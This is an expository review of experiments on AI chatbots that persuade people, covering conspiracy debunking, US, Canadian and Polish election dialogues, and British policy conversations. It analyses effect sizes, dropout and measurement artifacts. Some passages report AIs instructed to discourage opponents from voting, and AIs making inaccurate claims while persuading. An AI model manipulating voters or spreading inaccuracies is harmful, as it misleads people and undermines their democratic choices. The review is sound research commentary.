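To use the free-choice design with a chatbot, researchers would assign some people to a political conversation and others to an unrelated activity, and let the rest choose between the two. If few people choose the conversation, the design measures the effect on avoiders much more precisely than the effect on choosers. In a study of 4,000 people where 5% choose to talk politics with the chatbot and answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error by Srinivasan's formula would be about 2 points for avoiders and 38 for choosers.

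Such a study could easily distinguish a chatbot that moves avoiders by 10 points from one that moves them by 2, but distinguishing 2 points from zero would be difficult. Resentment at having no choice would matter less than in the earlier example. If resentment lowered ratings by 1 point, the estimate for avoiders would be about 1 point too low.

A conversation is harder to assign than an article, however, because it needs the other person's replies. Someone who would rather avoid it may quit or type "ok" until the conversation ends. To keep such people in the analysis, researchers would need to survey everyone they assigned, including those who refused, and report how much each person said. The result would be an intention-to-treat effect, which could be well below the effect of a full conversation.

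## AI dialogues with conspiracy believers

People who believe a conspiracy theory are a hard test for any persuader. Many psychologists have argued that such theories satisfy a need for certainty or control, which would give believers a motive to resist contrary evidence. Believers can also treat missing evidence as a sign of how well the conspirators covered their tracks. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that a chatbot conversation of about eight minutes lowered belief by roughly a fifth. The participants disagreed with the chatbot's position, and some were probably motivated reasoners, but all of them had signed up for a paid survey.

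### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

Participants first described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, summarized this in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of them to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The other 40% had a placebo conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

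In the treatment group, the model received each participant's reasons and rating, with an instruction to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. It could therefore address the evidence each person had cited instead of giving a general rebuttal. After three rounds, participants rated the same sentence again.

In Study 1, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Just over a quarter of treated believers ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. For Study 2, the researchers reworded the opening question and disabled pasting, in case participants were using chatbots to write their answers. The effect was 12.3 points, and it was 11.0 points in a supplementary study with people from Lucid, a supplier of survey respondents who tend to be less attentive.

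Treated believers gave about the same ratings ten days and two months after the conversation as they had right after it. About a third of participants in each group missed the two-month survey. If all of them had gone back to their original beliefs, the two-month effect would have been about 11.4 points (0.68 × 16.8), which is still large.

Believers also lowered their belief by about the same proportion as people with no firm view. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a theory they were unsure about. A chatbot that argued against it lowered their belief by 12.1 points, or 22% of the starting level. In the two original studies, the drops among treated believers were 21% and 19%. The comparison is loose because the model and the participants were different, but it does not suggest that believers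 are much harder to persuade.

### From 1,190 people to 774

Study 1 drew on CloudResearch's Connect panel, with quotas to match the US population on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Of the 1,190 people who began the survey, the researchers analyzed 774. They list these exclusions:

| Reason for exclusion | People |
|---|---|
| Failed a check on the quality of their writing | 70 |
| Failed an attention check | 13 |
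| Left before the conversation | 86 |
| Described no genuine conspiracy theory | 157 |
| Rated their theory below 50 | 56 |
| Received an inaccurate summary from the AI | 55 |

These add up to 437, which would leave 753 people instead of 774. The discrepancy is too small to matter for the results.

Some of the exclusions simply limit the study to believers, but the writing check was also meant to confirm that people were willing to answer open-ended questions. A believer who typed only "do your own research" might well have failed it. Some of the 86 people who left early may also have disliked being asked to explain themselves, though they may just have lost interest in the half-hour survey.

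However, the selection was not specific to conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) point out in *Just the Facts* that people enrolled in their experiments without knowing the subject, and that few left once they found out. The participants were survey takers, some of whom turned out to believe in a conspiracy.

Many of the theories may also have had little bearing on the participants' lives, so even confident believers could have had little to lose by changing their minds. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, note that the most common topic in the original experiments was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, at 15%. Only about 8% of participants chose a theory about health.

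### The most committed believers in the sample

Costello and colleagues looked for signs of resistance among participants with more at stake. The table compares their estimates for several groups with the overall results.

| Participants | Effect compared with control (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in Study 1 | 16.8 | 13.8 to 19.7 |
| Everyone in Study 2 | 12.3 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
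| Theory about COVID-19 | 11.8 | 7.0 to 16.6 |
| Theory about fraud in the 2020 election | 10.6 | 5.5 to 15.7 |
| Most conspiratorial tenth of the sample | 9.1 | 2.7 to 15.4 |
| Theory of the highest importance to their worldview | 5.8 | 0.3 to 11.4 |

The most conspiratorial tenth of participants endorsed nearly all of 15 well-known theories, many of them unrelated. Their beliefs changed less than average, although the trend across the whole range of conspiratorial thinking was not statistically significant. The trend for how important people considered their theory was significant. Among those who gave the highest rating, the effect was less than half the average in either study, and the interval extends almost to zero.

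Other estimates for this group are higher. Costello and colleagues also used a machine-learning method to estimate effects for people with particular combinations of traits, and the median estimate for those who called their theory extremely important was 9.7 points. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.8 points among people who rated their theory very or extremely important and 14.7 among everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Together, the estimates suggest that people who build their worldview around a theory respond half to two-thirds as strongly as other believers.

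People who distrusted AI or public institutions also changed their beliefs less in the original studies. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments in *Just the Facts* and found that each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with 2.1 more points of persuasion. People one standard deviation below average in trust still changed their beliefs by 10.7 points.

This finding matters for avoiders because people who distrust AI are presumably less likely to open a debunking chatbot. If so, the people who would choose to use one are the easiest for it to persuade. That would be the opposite of the result in the marijuana experiment with Fox and MSNBC articles, where people who preferred to avoid political news changed their views at least as much as everyone else.

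*Just the Facts* also examined beliefs that participants shared with family and friends. The effect was 7.3 points among the quarter of participants with the most support from people close to them. But these participants gave their second rating minutes after a private conversation, before anyone they knew could argue back.

Costello and colleagues think it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot, and they say it remains to be seen whether one would work on people who take part in conspiracy groups or events. The estimate of 5.8 points doesn't answer that question, because a survey respondent can call a theory extremely important without ever having met another believer. An active member who gives up the theory might lose friends as well as an explanation of the world.

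### Facts, stories and questions

To find out why the conversations work, *Just the Facts* varied the chatbot's instructions and how the researchers introduced it. The table shows how much belief fell in five versions of the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants in all.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
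| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Introduced to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

In the version without evidence, the AI still told participants that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to empathy. This was the only version that clearly did worse than the standard one, which suggests that facts matter. The other changes may also matter, because most groups had around 130 people and the experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than 6 or 7 points.

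Stories seemed to have more effect than facts in Costello, Pennycook and colleagues' AI conversations about immigration. The contrast with the conspiracy dialogues may come from the different outcomes measured. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so evidence can contradict it, while coldness toward a group of people may not depend on any particular claim.

In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, some participants got a single message from the AI and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. This doesn't show that a single message would work as well on people who refuse to chat, though it could reach them in search results or under a social media post. The participants had already written out their theory and their evidence, and the message answered what they had written. Someone scrolling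 past a post has given the AI far less information to respond to, and can ignore the message.

A chatbot that only asks questions seems less effective with committed believers. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, surveyed 2,036 Americans and asked those who agreed with a conspiracy theory to reflect on it. Some talked with a chatbot that asked for their reasons and then their doubts, without offering facts. Others wrote down their reasons or their reservations. Belief fell on average in every group, and the chatbot did no better than the writing tasks.

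None of these exercises had a significant effect on the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the believers who pose the greatest social problems may be immune to this kind of intervention. The average fall is also hard to interpret. People selected for giving a high rating tend to give a slightly lower one when asked again, whatever happens in between, and every participant did some kind of reflection task, so there was no group without one for comparison.

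### An AI or a human expert

The original results may have occurred because believers see an AI as neutral and so have less reason to resist it than a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this by telling some participants that they were talking to an expert, although all participants were talking to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between those told they were talking to an expert and the others. Many in the expert group seem to have believed what they were told, since 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI.

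In other experiments, people changed their beliefs more when they thought they were talking to a human. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, reports that a human expert label increased belief change, while a ChatGPT label did not. Ballot and colleagues found a larger gap on conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker.

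The 13.8-point figure may be somewhat too high because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and people who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. But the excluded participants started with similar beliefs to those who stayed, so the exclusions probably don't account for the whole gap. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. The 7.9-point result is itself a useful check on the original results, since it comes from a separate team and a topic that people may take more personally than the Kennedy assassination.

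### Prejudice, breaking news and elections

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder case because believers may also dislike Jews and want the theories to be true. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues on the Anti-Defamation League's website, describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who rated at least one of six such theories as more likely true than false. About half of the people surveyed qualified. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with an unrelated chat, similar to the effect on belief in other conspiracy theories.

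The effect was weaker among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall, and among those who viewed Jews least favorably. Average warmth toward Jews did not change significantly, but it rose by 7.3 points among the 266 people who started with an unfavorable view.

A month later, about half of the immediate change in belief was still detectable. Treated participants had mostly kept their new views, with belief at 82 points before the conversation, 67 after it and 70 at the follow-up. But belief in the control group had declined in the meantime, which narrowed the gap between the groups.

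A chatbot has fewer facts to offer when a theory is only days old. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments shortly after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with Google's Gemini lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points compared with a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait for it.

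Participants did not reliably become more skeptical about later events. Those who had discussed the Trump shooting were less likely to see a cover-up in a second attempt on his life two months later. But those who had discussed Kirk's death were no more skeptical than the control group about an attack on a Michigan church. The estimated effect was −0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.4.

The smallest effects come from an experiment that did not select believers. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,432 registered voters from YouGov's panel in the last two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Participants received an AI-written rebuttal of rumors about voter fraud or voter rolls, as an article or from a chatbot, and then read real articles that promoted the rumors. The rebuttal lowered agreement with the rumors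 by 0.32 points on a 0–10 scale, and by 0.20 points in a follow-up survey after the election.

On a 100-point scale, the immediate effect would be about 3 points, less than a third of the effect among believers in election fraud in the original experiments. Several differences could explain this. Democrats began at about 2.5 out of 10, so they had little room to move down. The chatbot followed a script, and participants could skip its questions and read the other side's case before answering. The estimate is also an intention-to-treat effect, and the effect was larger among participants who sent at least three messages or spent at least five seconds on the article.

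Republicans, who began at about 7 out of 10, also moved away from the rumors immediately after treatment. In Goel's study, ChatGPT made people less certain of most of the false or unsupported beliefs she tested, and 29% of participants switched to a more accurate position. The exceptions were Republican-aligned beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. Ballot and colleagues found an effect on COVID-19 theories, so the subject alone can't explain the vaccine exception.

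### Believers who quit the conversation

In the original studies, dropout was low (1.8% and 3.7%) and similar in the treatment and control groups. Later experiments had higher dropout, in some cases mainly from the debunking conversation. In an experiment run after the Trump shooting, 32 participants quit the debunking group, compared with 3 from the unrelated chat and none from the list of facts, although the debunking group was only about twice as large as each of the others. These 32 had agreed to take a survey but quit because of the argument, or perhaps because of its length.

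Costello and colleagues kept participants who dropped out in their main analysis by assuming that those participants' beliefs had not changed. Even with the least favorable pattern of dropout, the AI dialogues still had an effect on belief in people's own theories compared with the unrelated chat, but the range of plausible effects included zero when the dialogues were compared with the list of facts.

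Dropout was much higher in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, which recruited through Lucid. About 43% of participants in the AI group and 48% in the expert group did not finish. If about 45% of believers dropped out and the conversation had no effect on those who left, the 10-point fall would average about 5.5 points across all believers assigned to it. In the election experiment, YouGov randomized 8,093 people and had 5,431 complete responses after removing some that were too fast or of poor quality.

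Counting people who quit as unchanged is reasonable for most of them, but it could overstate how well the dialogues work. A believer who quits in irritation may be more convinced than before that powerful people want to silence the theory. Rabb and colleagues similarly worry that people could come to see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy.

### Telling the researchers what they want to hear

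After several minutes of hearing why their theory is wrong, participants can easily guess which answer the researchers would like. Some may give it out of politeness, or because they think cooperative people get invited back for future studies. The results may therefore not generalize to people using a chatbot at home, who have no researcher to please.

Rabb and colleagues designed one control group to measure how much of the effect came from participants' wish to please the researchers. After an unrelated chat, this group read a message saying that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message made the study's purpose obvious but gave no counterevidence. The debunking conversation still reduced belief by 9.3 points more than this control did. A wish to please could therefore account for about 3.8 points of the full 13.1-point effect,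 and some of that may be a real change of mind.

The test is imperfect because a blunt warning may have annoyed people enough to cancel out any wish to cooperate, and because ignoring one message is easier than resisting a patient partner for several rounds. But the version of the conversation without evidence in *Just the Facts* kept the back-and-forth and the AI's open disagreement, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. If politeness explained the effect, belief should have fallen about as much as in the standard conversation. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds also made no detectable difference.

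The experiments with people who were unsure about a theory support the same conclusion. A standard version of GPT-4o that argued for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, the increase was 4.6 points, even though participants could see just as clearly which side it was arguing for. The two samples were recruited separately, so this comparison is weaker than a randomized one.

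The lasting effects do not rule out the possibility that some participants only said they had changed their minds. Costello and colleagues consider it implausible that participants would still be trying to please the researchers one or two months later. But the follow-ups in the original study repeated the same question about the same theory, and people who remembered conceding may have wanted to be consistent. The Miami canvassing experiment avoided this problem by using surveys with no visible connection to the canvassers.

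Behavior would be better evidence than ratings. In Study 2 of the original research, treated participants said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. Their willingness to join a protest supporting it did not fall significantly, though it was low to begin with.

Costello and colleagues also offered each participant the chance to sign a petition against their theory, written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model often got the task wrong. For one participant who thought the government was hiding aliens, it wrote a petition calling for more government transparency about aliens. Independent raters judged that only about half of the petitions they assessed opposed the participant's theory, so the researchers dropped the measure.

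## AI dialogues about candidates and policies

A chatbot can answer a conspiracy theory with evidence about what happened, but choosing between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump also involves values and party loyalty. Ordinary campaign contact has had close to no effect on such choices. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, December 2025) reports experiments in which AI models argued for candidates in three national elections. Many participants supported the other side, so the experiments provide evidence about opponents. They provide less evidence about people who avoid persuasion attempts, because everyone had chosen to take part in a survey.

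### Harris and Trump

In late August and early September 2024, the researchers recruited 2,306 Americans from two online panels. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump). They picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote how the candidates differed on it. Then they exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. The AI could search the internet and had instructions to be respectful and fact-based.

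Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Nature Asia (2025) says they also knew it would try to persuade them, but Lin and colleagues report that the survey described the AI as neutral and revealed its instructions only in a debriefing. Opponents may therefore have been less guarded than they would be with a campaign's own chatbot.

No group had an unrelated conversation, so the main result compares people who talked with the pro-Trump AI with people who talked with the pro-Harris AI. The first group ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump. The researchers estimated by regression that the gap was about 3.8 points after conversations about policy and 2 points after conversations about personal qualities. Each gap combines the effects of both AIs. If each AI moves people 1.5 points toward its candidate, the gap is 3 points, but a campaign with one chatbot would gain only 1.5.

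Most of the movement came from people who opposed the AI's candidate. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland that in policy conversations the pro-Harris AI moved Trump supporters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump AI moved Harris supporters 2.3 points toward Trump. These shifts average about 3 points. The gap of 3.8 is the sum of the opponents' and supporters' shifts, so people who already favored the AI's candidate must have moved only about 0.8 points further. Smithsonian Magazine likewise reports that talking with an agreeable bot strengthened people's existing views.

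### A ballot measure on psychedelics

In the week before the November 2024 election, Lin and colleagues ran a second experiment with 501 people in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalize some psychedelic drugs. This one did include control conversations. Strong opponents of the measure (below 20 on a 0–100 scale of support) talked with either a control AI or one that argued for the measure, and strong supporters (above 80) talked with either a control AI or one that argued against it. Everyone in between talked with an AI that argued for one side or the other.

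| Starting view | People | Comparison | Difference in support (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 99 | AI for the measure, against control | +14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| In between | 193 | AI for the measure, against AI opposed to it | +22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Strong supporters | 209 | AI opposed to the measure, against control | −5.6 | −8.9 to −2.3 |

If the two AIs were equally effective on people in the middle, each moved them by about 11 points. Strong opponents of legalization therefore moved at least as far as people without a firm view, although the estimate for opponents is imprecise. Strong supporters seem to have moved less, but this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and the researchers then withdrew a comment on it.

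An extreme rating on such a question may not reflect much commitment. Someone can answer "strongly no" to legal psychedelics without having thought about the subject or belonging to a party that cares about it. The changes were also fairly specific, since strong opponents became more favorable to legal psychedelics in general but their views on legal cannabis did not detectably change.

### Why the American presidential effect was smaller

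The researchers ran two more experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* shows that referees had asked for evidence about how the AI persuades people. Canadians talked with an AI that favored either Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. Poles talked with one that favored either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, who later met in the presidential runoff. In each country, the researchers instructed some of the AIs not to use facts.

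| Election | People in standard conversations | Gap between rival AIs (points) | 95% interval | Gap without facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 523 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | 2.2 |

The Canadian and Polish gaps are about 3.5 times the American gap overall and about 2.6 times the gap in the American policy conversations. The second comparison is fairer because all the Canadians and Poles discussed policy.

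Lin and colleagues suggest that American voters had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, that an AI had little to add. This fits with campaign experiments, in which contact works better when voters know less. The Massachusetts result also supports this explanation, since Americans changed their views substantially on an unfamiliar question even in the last week of the campaign.

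There are other possible reasons, including two that the researchers raise. The United States has a two-party contest, while Canadians and Poles had more parties or candidates to choose from. The American AI was also told to discourage opponents from voting, and the researchers think this may have muddled its message. They dropped that instruction for the Canadian experiment.

Party attachment could matter too. In the US, which AI people talked with made no detectable difference to how warmly they felt toward Democrats or Republicans. In Canada, people who talked with the pro-Poilievre AI felt about 4 points warmer toward Conservatives than those who talked with the opposing AI. Voters' knowledge and loyalty, the party system and the AI's instructions all differed between the experiments, so the results can't show which of these reduced the American effect. Still, a forecast for a referendum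 or a less familiar candidate shouldn't rely on results from a US presidential race, or vice versa.

### Conversations without facts

Preventing the AI from using facts shrank the gap between rival AIs by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. Removing personalization in Poland, so that the AI made arguments meant for voters in general, had no significant effect. Neither did removing the detailed advice on how to persuade.

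However, the no-facts instructions also ruled out counterevidence, critical thinking and any strategy based on reasons. A referee doubted that an AI could produce anything meaningful under them, so the researchers published examples. In one, the AI compares Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener. The experiments therefore show that specific claims persuade people better than vague praise does, but not that such claims would beat a well-told story about a real person, which worked for deep canvassers.

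Inaccurate claims could still be useful in a conversation. One pro-Trump AI told a participant about a mother in Las Vegas whose son had gone to private school on a voucher. The researchers' fact-checking model rated the passage 20 out of 100 for accuracy. In all three countries, the AIs supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the opposing candidates, but they were no more persuasive. In a real campaign, a voter opposed to the candidate may also hear the other side dispute a doubtful claim, whereas these participants answered the final questions straight after the chat.

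### Are opponents really easier to move?

In all three elections, opponents moved further toward the AI's candidate than supporters did. The scale itself could produce much of this difference, so the result doesn't necessarily support the surprising conclusion that people are most open to arguments they disagree with.

One reason supporters of the AI's candidate moved less than opponents is the ceiling effect. A Trump supporter who starts at 100 can't move any further toward Trump. In their replies to the referees of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers say that most supporters started at or very near the end of the scale. If three-quarters of them had no room to move and the rest moved 3 points, as far as opponents did, the average for supporters would be 0.75 points, close to the 0.8 implied by the American results. Ceilings alone could therefore explain the difference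 in the US.

Two of the referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, suggested leaving out people who already gave the AI's candidate the highest possible rating, as a partial check for a ceiling effect. The researchers offered to add this check but preferred their own approach of reporting supporters and opponents separately. That approach shows how far opponents moved without a ceiling effect, but not how far supporters would have moved without one.

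The second reason is that extreme answers tend to drift toward the middle when people are asked again. This drift moves opponents' answers in the direction the AI is pushing and supporters' answers in the opposite direction, so opponents look more persuadable than they are and supporters look less persuadable than they are.

The Polish experiment gives an idea of how large the drift might be. When an AI argued for Nawrocki without using facts, his own supporters moved 3.3 points away from him. Lin and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the AI, as if its weak arguments had put people off. But participants as a whole moved 0.4 points toward Nawrocki. His supporters made up 44% of the full Polish sample, and if they made up the same share of this group, his opponents must have moved about 3.3 points toward him:

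0.44 × (−3.3) + 0.56 × 3.3 ≈ 0.4

If the AI had persuaded almost nobody, one would expect people at both ends to move toward the middle by equal amounts. With its standard instructions, the pro-Nawrocki AI moved people by 5.2 points on average. If it had moved everyone by that much, a 3.3-point drift toward the middle would have made the effect look like 8.5 points among opponents and 1.9 among supporters.

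Drift was probably smaller in the US, where people's answers were more stable. The US regression, which relies mainly on starting preference, explains 94% of the variation in final preference, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. Drift can't explain the gaps between rival AIs, because random assignment gives both AIs the same mix of people. So there is good evidence that opponents moved, but only weak evidence that they moved more than supporters would have with equal room on the scale.

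The Massachusetts experiment avoids the drift problem because strong opponents who had a control conversation would have drifted too. Its estimate of 14.8 points is the best evidence in the study that people with extreme ratings can change them, though it comes from only 99 people.

### The claim against motivated reasoning

Lin and colleagues argue that their findings contradict theories of politically motivated reasoning. As they describe these theories, political motives blind people to facts that challenge their position, so unwelcome facts should have little effect. In a draft discussion in the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, they call their results "starkly inconsistent" with that prediction.

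People who had written down their reasons for preferring one candidate still shifted toward the other when an AI gave them facts supporting that candidate. In Canada and Poland, people shifted much less when the AI gave no facts.

A weaker version says that people give unwelcome facts less weight but don't ignore them. These results are compatible with it because nobody knows how far the same conversation would have moved an impartial person. Parallel movement in survey experiments is compatible with it for the same reason.

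Some findings are what we would expect under the weaker version. The effect was smallest in the US presidential race, where partisan motives are presumably strongest, and it was consistently smaller among people who were more involved in politics. But greater knowledge could explain both patterns equally well, since involved people and American voters had probably heard more of the arguments already. The claim also relies mainly on the comparison between facts and no facts, which comes only from Canada and Poland.

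To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change people's motives while keeping the facts the same. For instance, they might remind half the participants of their party loyalty before the conversation and see whether the same facts persuaded that half less.

### What was left after a month

Lin and colleagues surveyed the American participants again an average of 41 days after the conversation, and 84% responded. They estimate that about a third of the immediate change in candidate preference remained. If everyone who didn't respond had gone back to their original view, the share would be a quarter.

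For these estimates, the researchers checked whether people who had changed more right after the conversation were still further from their original position at the follow-up, rather than comparing the two groups. In their simulations, this method detected lasting effects about twice as often as a direct comparison did. But it counts every immediate change as an effect of the AI. A participant who shifted because writing about the election had made him think again would also count toward persistence, whatever the AI said.

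In the direct comparison, the remaining gap was 26% of the original, or about three-quarters of a point, and was not statistically significant. People who had talked with the pro-Harris AI were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked with the pro-Trump AI (0.4 to 5.5). The share who said they would vote for Trump did not differ between the two groups.

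A gap of less than a point between two rival AIs is hard to distinguish from the near-zero effect of campaign contact. The effects of AI dialogues look much larger than those of campaigns partly because researchers measured them right afterward.

### Stated votes and actual votes

The researchers told participants before the election what the AI had been trying to do, to avoid influencing real votes. All their voting results therefore measure what people said they would do.

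In the US, the pro-Harris AI raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump AI raised Trump's share by 1.4. For comparison, the 2016 campaign ads tested by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck moved vote intention by 0.7 points. The effects on stated votes did not differ significantly between supporters and opponents, unlike the effects on the 0–100 scale. In Canada and Poland, a candidate's share of stated votes was 6 to 10 points higher among people who talked to the AI supporting that candidate than among people who talked to the rival AI.

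The AI in the American experiment also tried to raise turnout among its candidate's supporters and lower it among opponents. Supporters became about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote. The AI shifted opponents' ratings of the candidates a little but had no detectable effect on whether they planned to vote.

Before the conversation, most participants put their chance of voting at 100%, but such answers track behavior only loosely. Researchers could match participants to public turnout records to check whether they voted, but could not check how they voted because the ballot is secret.

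### The referee's objection about willing participants

In the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an anonymous referee wrote that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot "may be more open to new arguments", especially on a survey platform where people expect to complete a task. Distraction, cynicism and reluctance might make the same conversation less persuasive in a real campaign.

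The researchers called this an important point and added a passage to the article. They conceded that campaigns would struggle to get voters to engage with a chatbot, especially the opposition supporters who had responded most. They wrote that people who join survey panels and choose studies involving AI may show larger effects than people who don't, and that it remains to be seen how effective such a chatbot would be in a campaign. They also described the effects, particularly the American ones, as not much larger than those of traditional ads. Science in Poland reported a larger difference, putting the effects at roughly four times those of ads in 2016 and 2020.

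The concession didn't lead to a new analysis, but the study contains some indirect evidence. In every election, as in the conspiracy dialogues, people who trusted AI more moved further, though even those with low trust moved significantly. This supports the referee's suspicion, since people who distrust AI are probably also less willing to chat with it. But these analyses were exploratory, and everyone in them had agreed to take part, so they can't show how people who distrust AI too much to join the study would respond.

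Another referee asked about participants who quit, since those who stayed might be more receptive to AI. About 6% dropped out in the US, 10% in Canada and 11% in Poland. The survey software saved only complete conversations, so the researchers couldn't tell when people had left or what they had just read. Dropout was similar with both AIs.

The starting preferences of people who finished the conversation differed by only about 2 points between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump AIs, which is well within chance. The gap would have been larger if many Trump supporters had quit the pro-Harris AI and equally many Harris supporters had quit the pro-Trump AI, even though the dropout totals would still have been similar. Few opponents seem to have quit once the conversation was part of a survey they had agreed to take.

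Vargiu and Nai (2025), the two referees who had signed their reviews, raised similar doubts in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the article. They point out that people in real political settings often choose whether to talk to a persuasive AI, hear many competing messages, and can ignore sources they don't like.

### Disagreement on 707 British issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* was published in *Science* the same month and is far larger, with more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 AI models. It covers 707 policy issues instead of candidates, and its control groups had no persuasive conversation, so its effects don't need halving.

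A 200-word message from GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model raised it by about 9. The later GPT-4.5 raised it by 6.9 points with a message and 10.5 with a conversation. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained, or roughly 3 to 4 points. That is several times the gap that remained in the US presidential experiment, which again suggests that policy views are easier to shift than a preference between two famous candidates.

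Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), however, report in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This may not conflict with the British study, because an advantage of 3 points is easy to miss without a very large sample. Either way, most of the effect in the British study came from text that people only had to read, as in the conspiracy experiment that tested a single message.

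The British researchers also estimated that combining all the most effective techniques would shift opinions by 16 points on average and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed, according to Vargiu and Nai. The same settings made the AI less accurate.

Opponents' greater room to move on the scale could again explain much of the difference. Suppose half the participants disagree and start at 25 on average, while the other half start at 80. For the overall average shift to be 16 points, the second group must move 6. Opponents would then move 26 of the 75 points available to them, or 35%, and the others 6 of their 20, or 30%. The starting points are invented, but they show how opponents can move four times as far and still be about equally persuadable. The 26-point shift matters more to a persuader who wants to turn opponents into supporters, but the percentages are more informative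 about whether disagreement makes people resist.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) provides some evidence that AI can bring opposed groups closer together. The paper describes two US experiments with representative samples, on the war in Ukraine and immigration policy. In the first, AI chatbots reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted for a month. Polarization can fall only if at least one side moves toward the other, so some participants must have moved toward a view they had opposed.

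### Stronger models and human experts

If resistance is only a matter of degree, a more persuasive AI might overcome more of it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. Later adjustments to a model could matter more. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, though the two were thought to be the same size.

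The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a participant's opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, similar to that of the older GPT-4o. In the election experiments, by contrast, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in average persuasiveness between GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models in Canada, or between GPT and DeepSeek models in Poland.

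However, the model that picked the replies had learned from 56,283 conversations with people who had signed up for a study. It could learn which replies changed those people's opinions, but not how to keep someone who avoids such conversations from leaving. Tuning a campaign chatbot this way might widen the gap between its effect in tests and its effect on the public.

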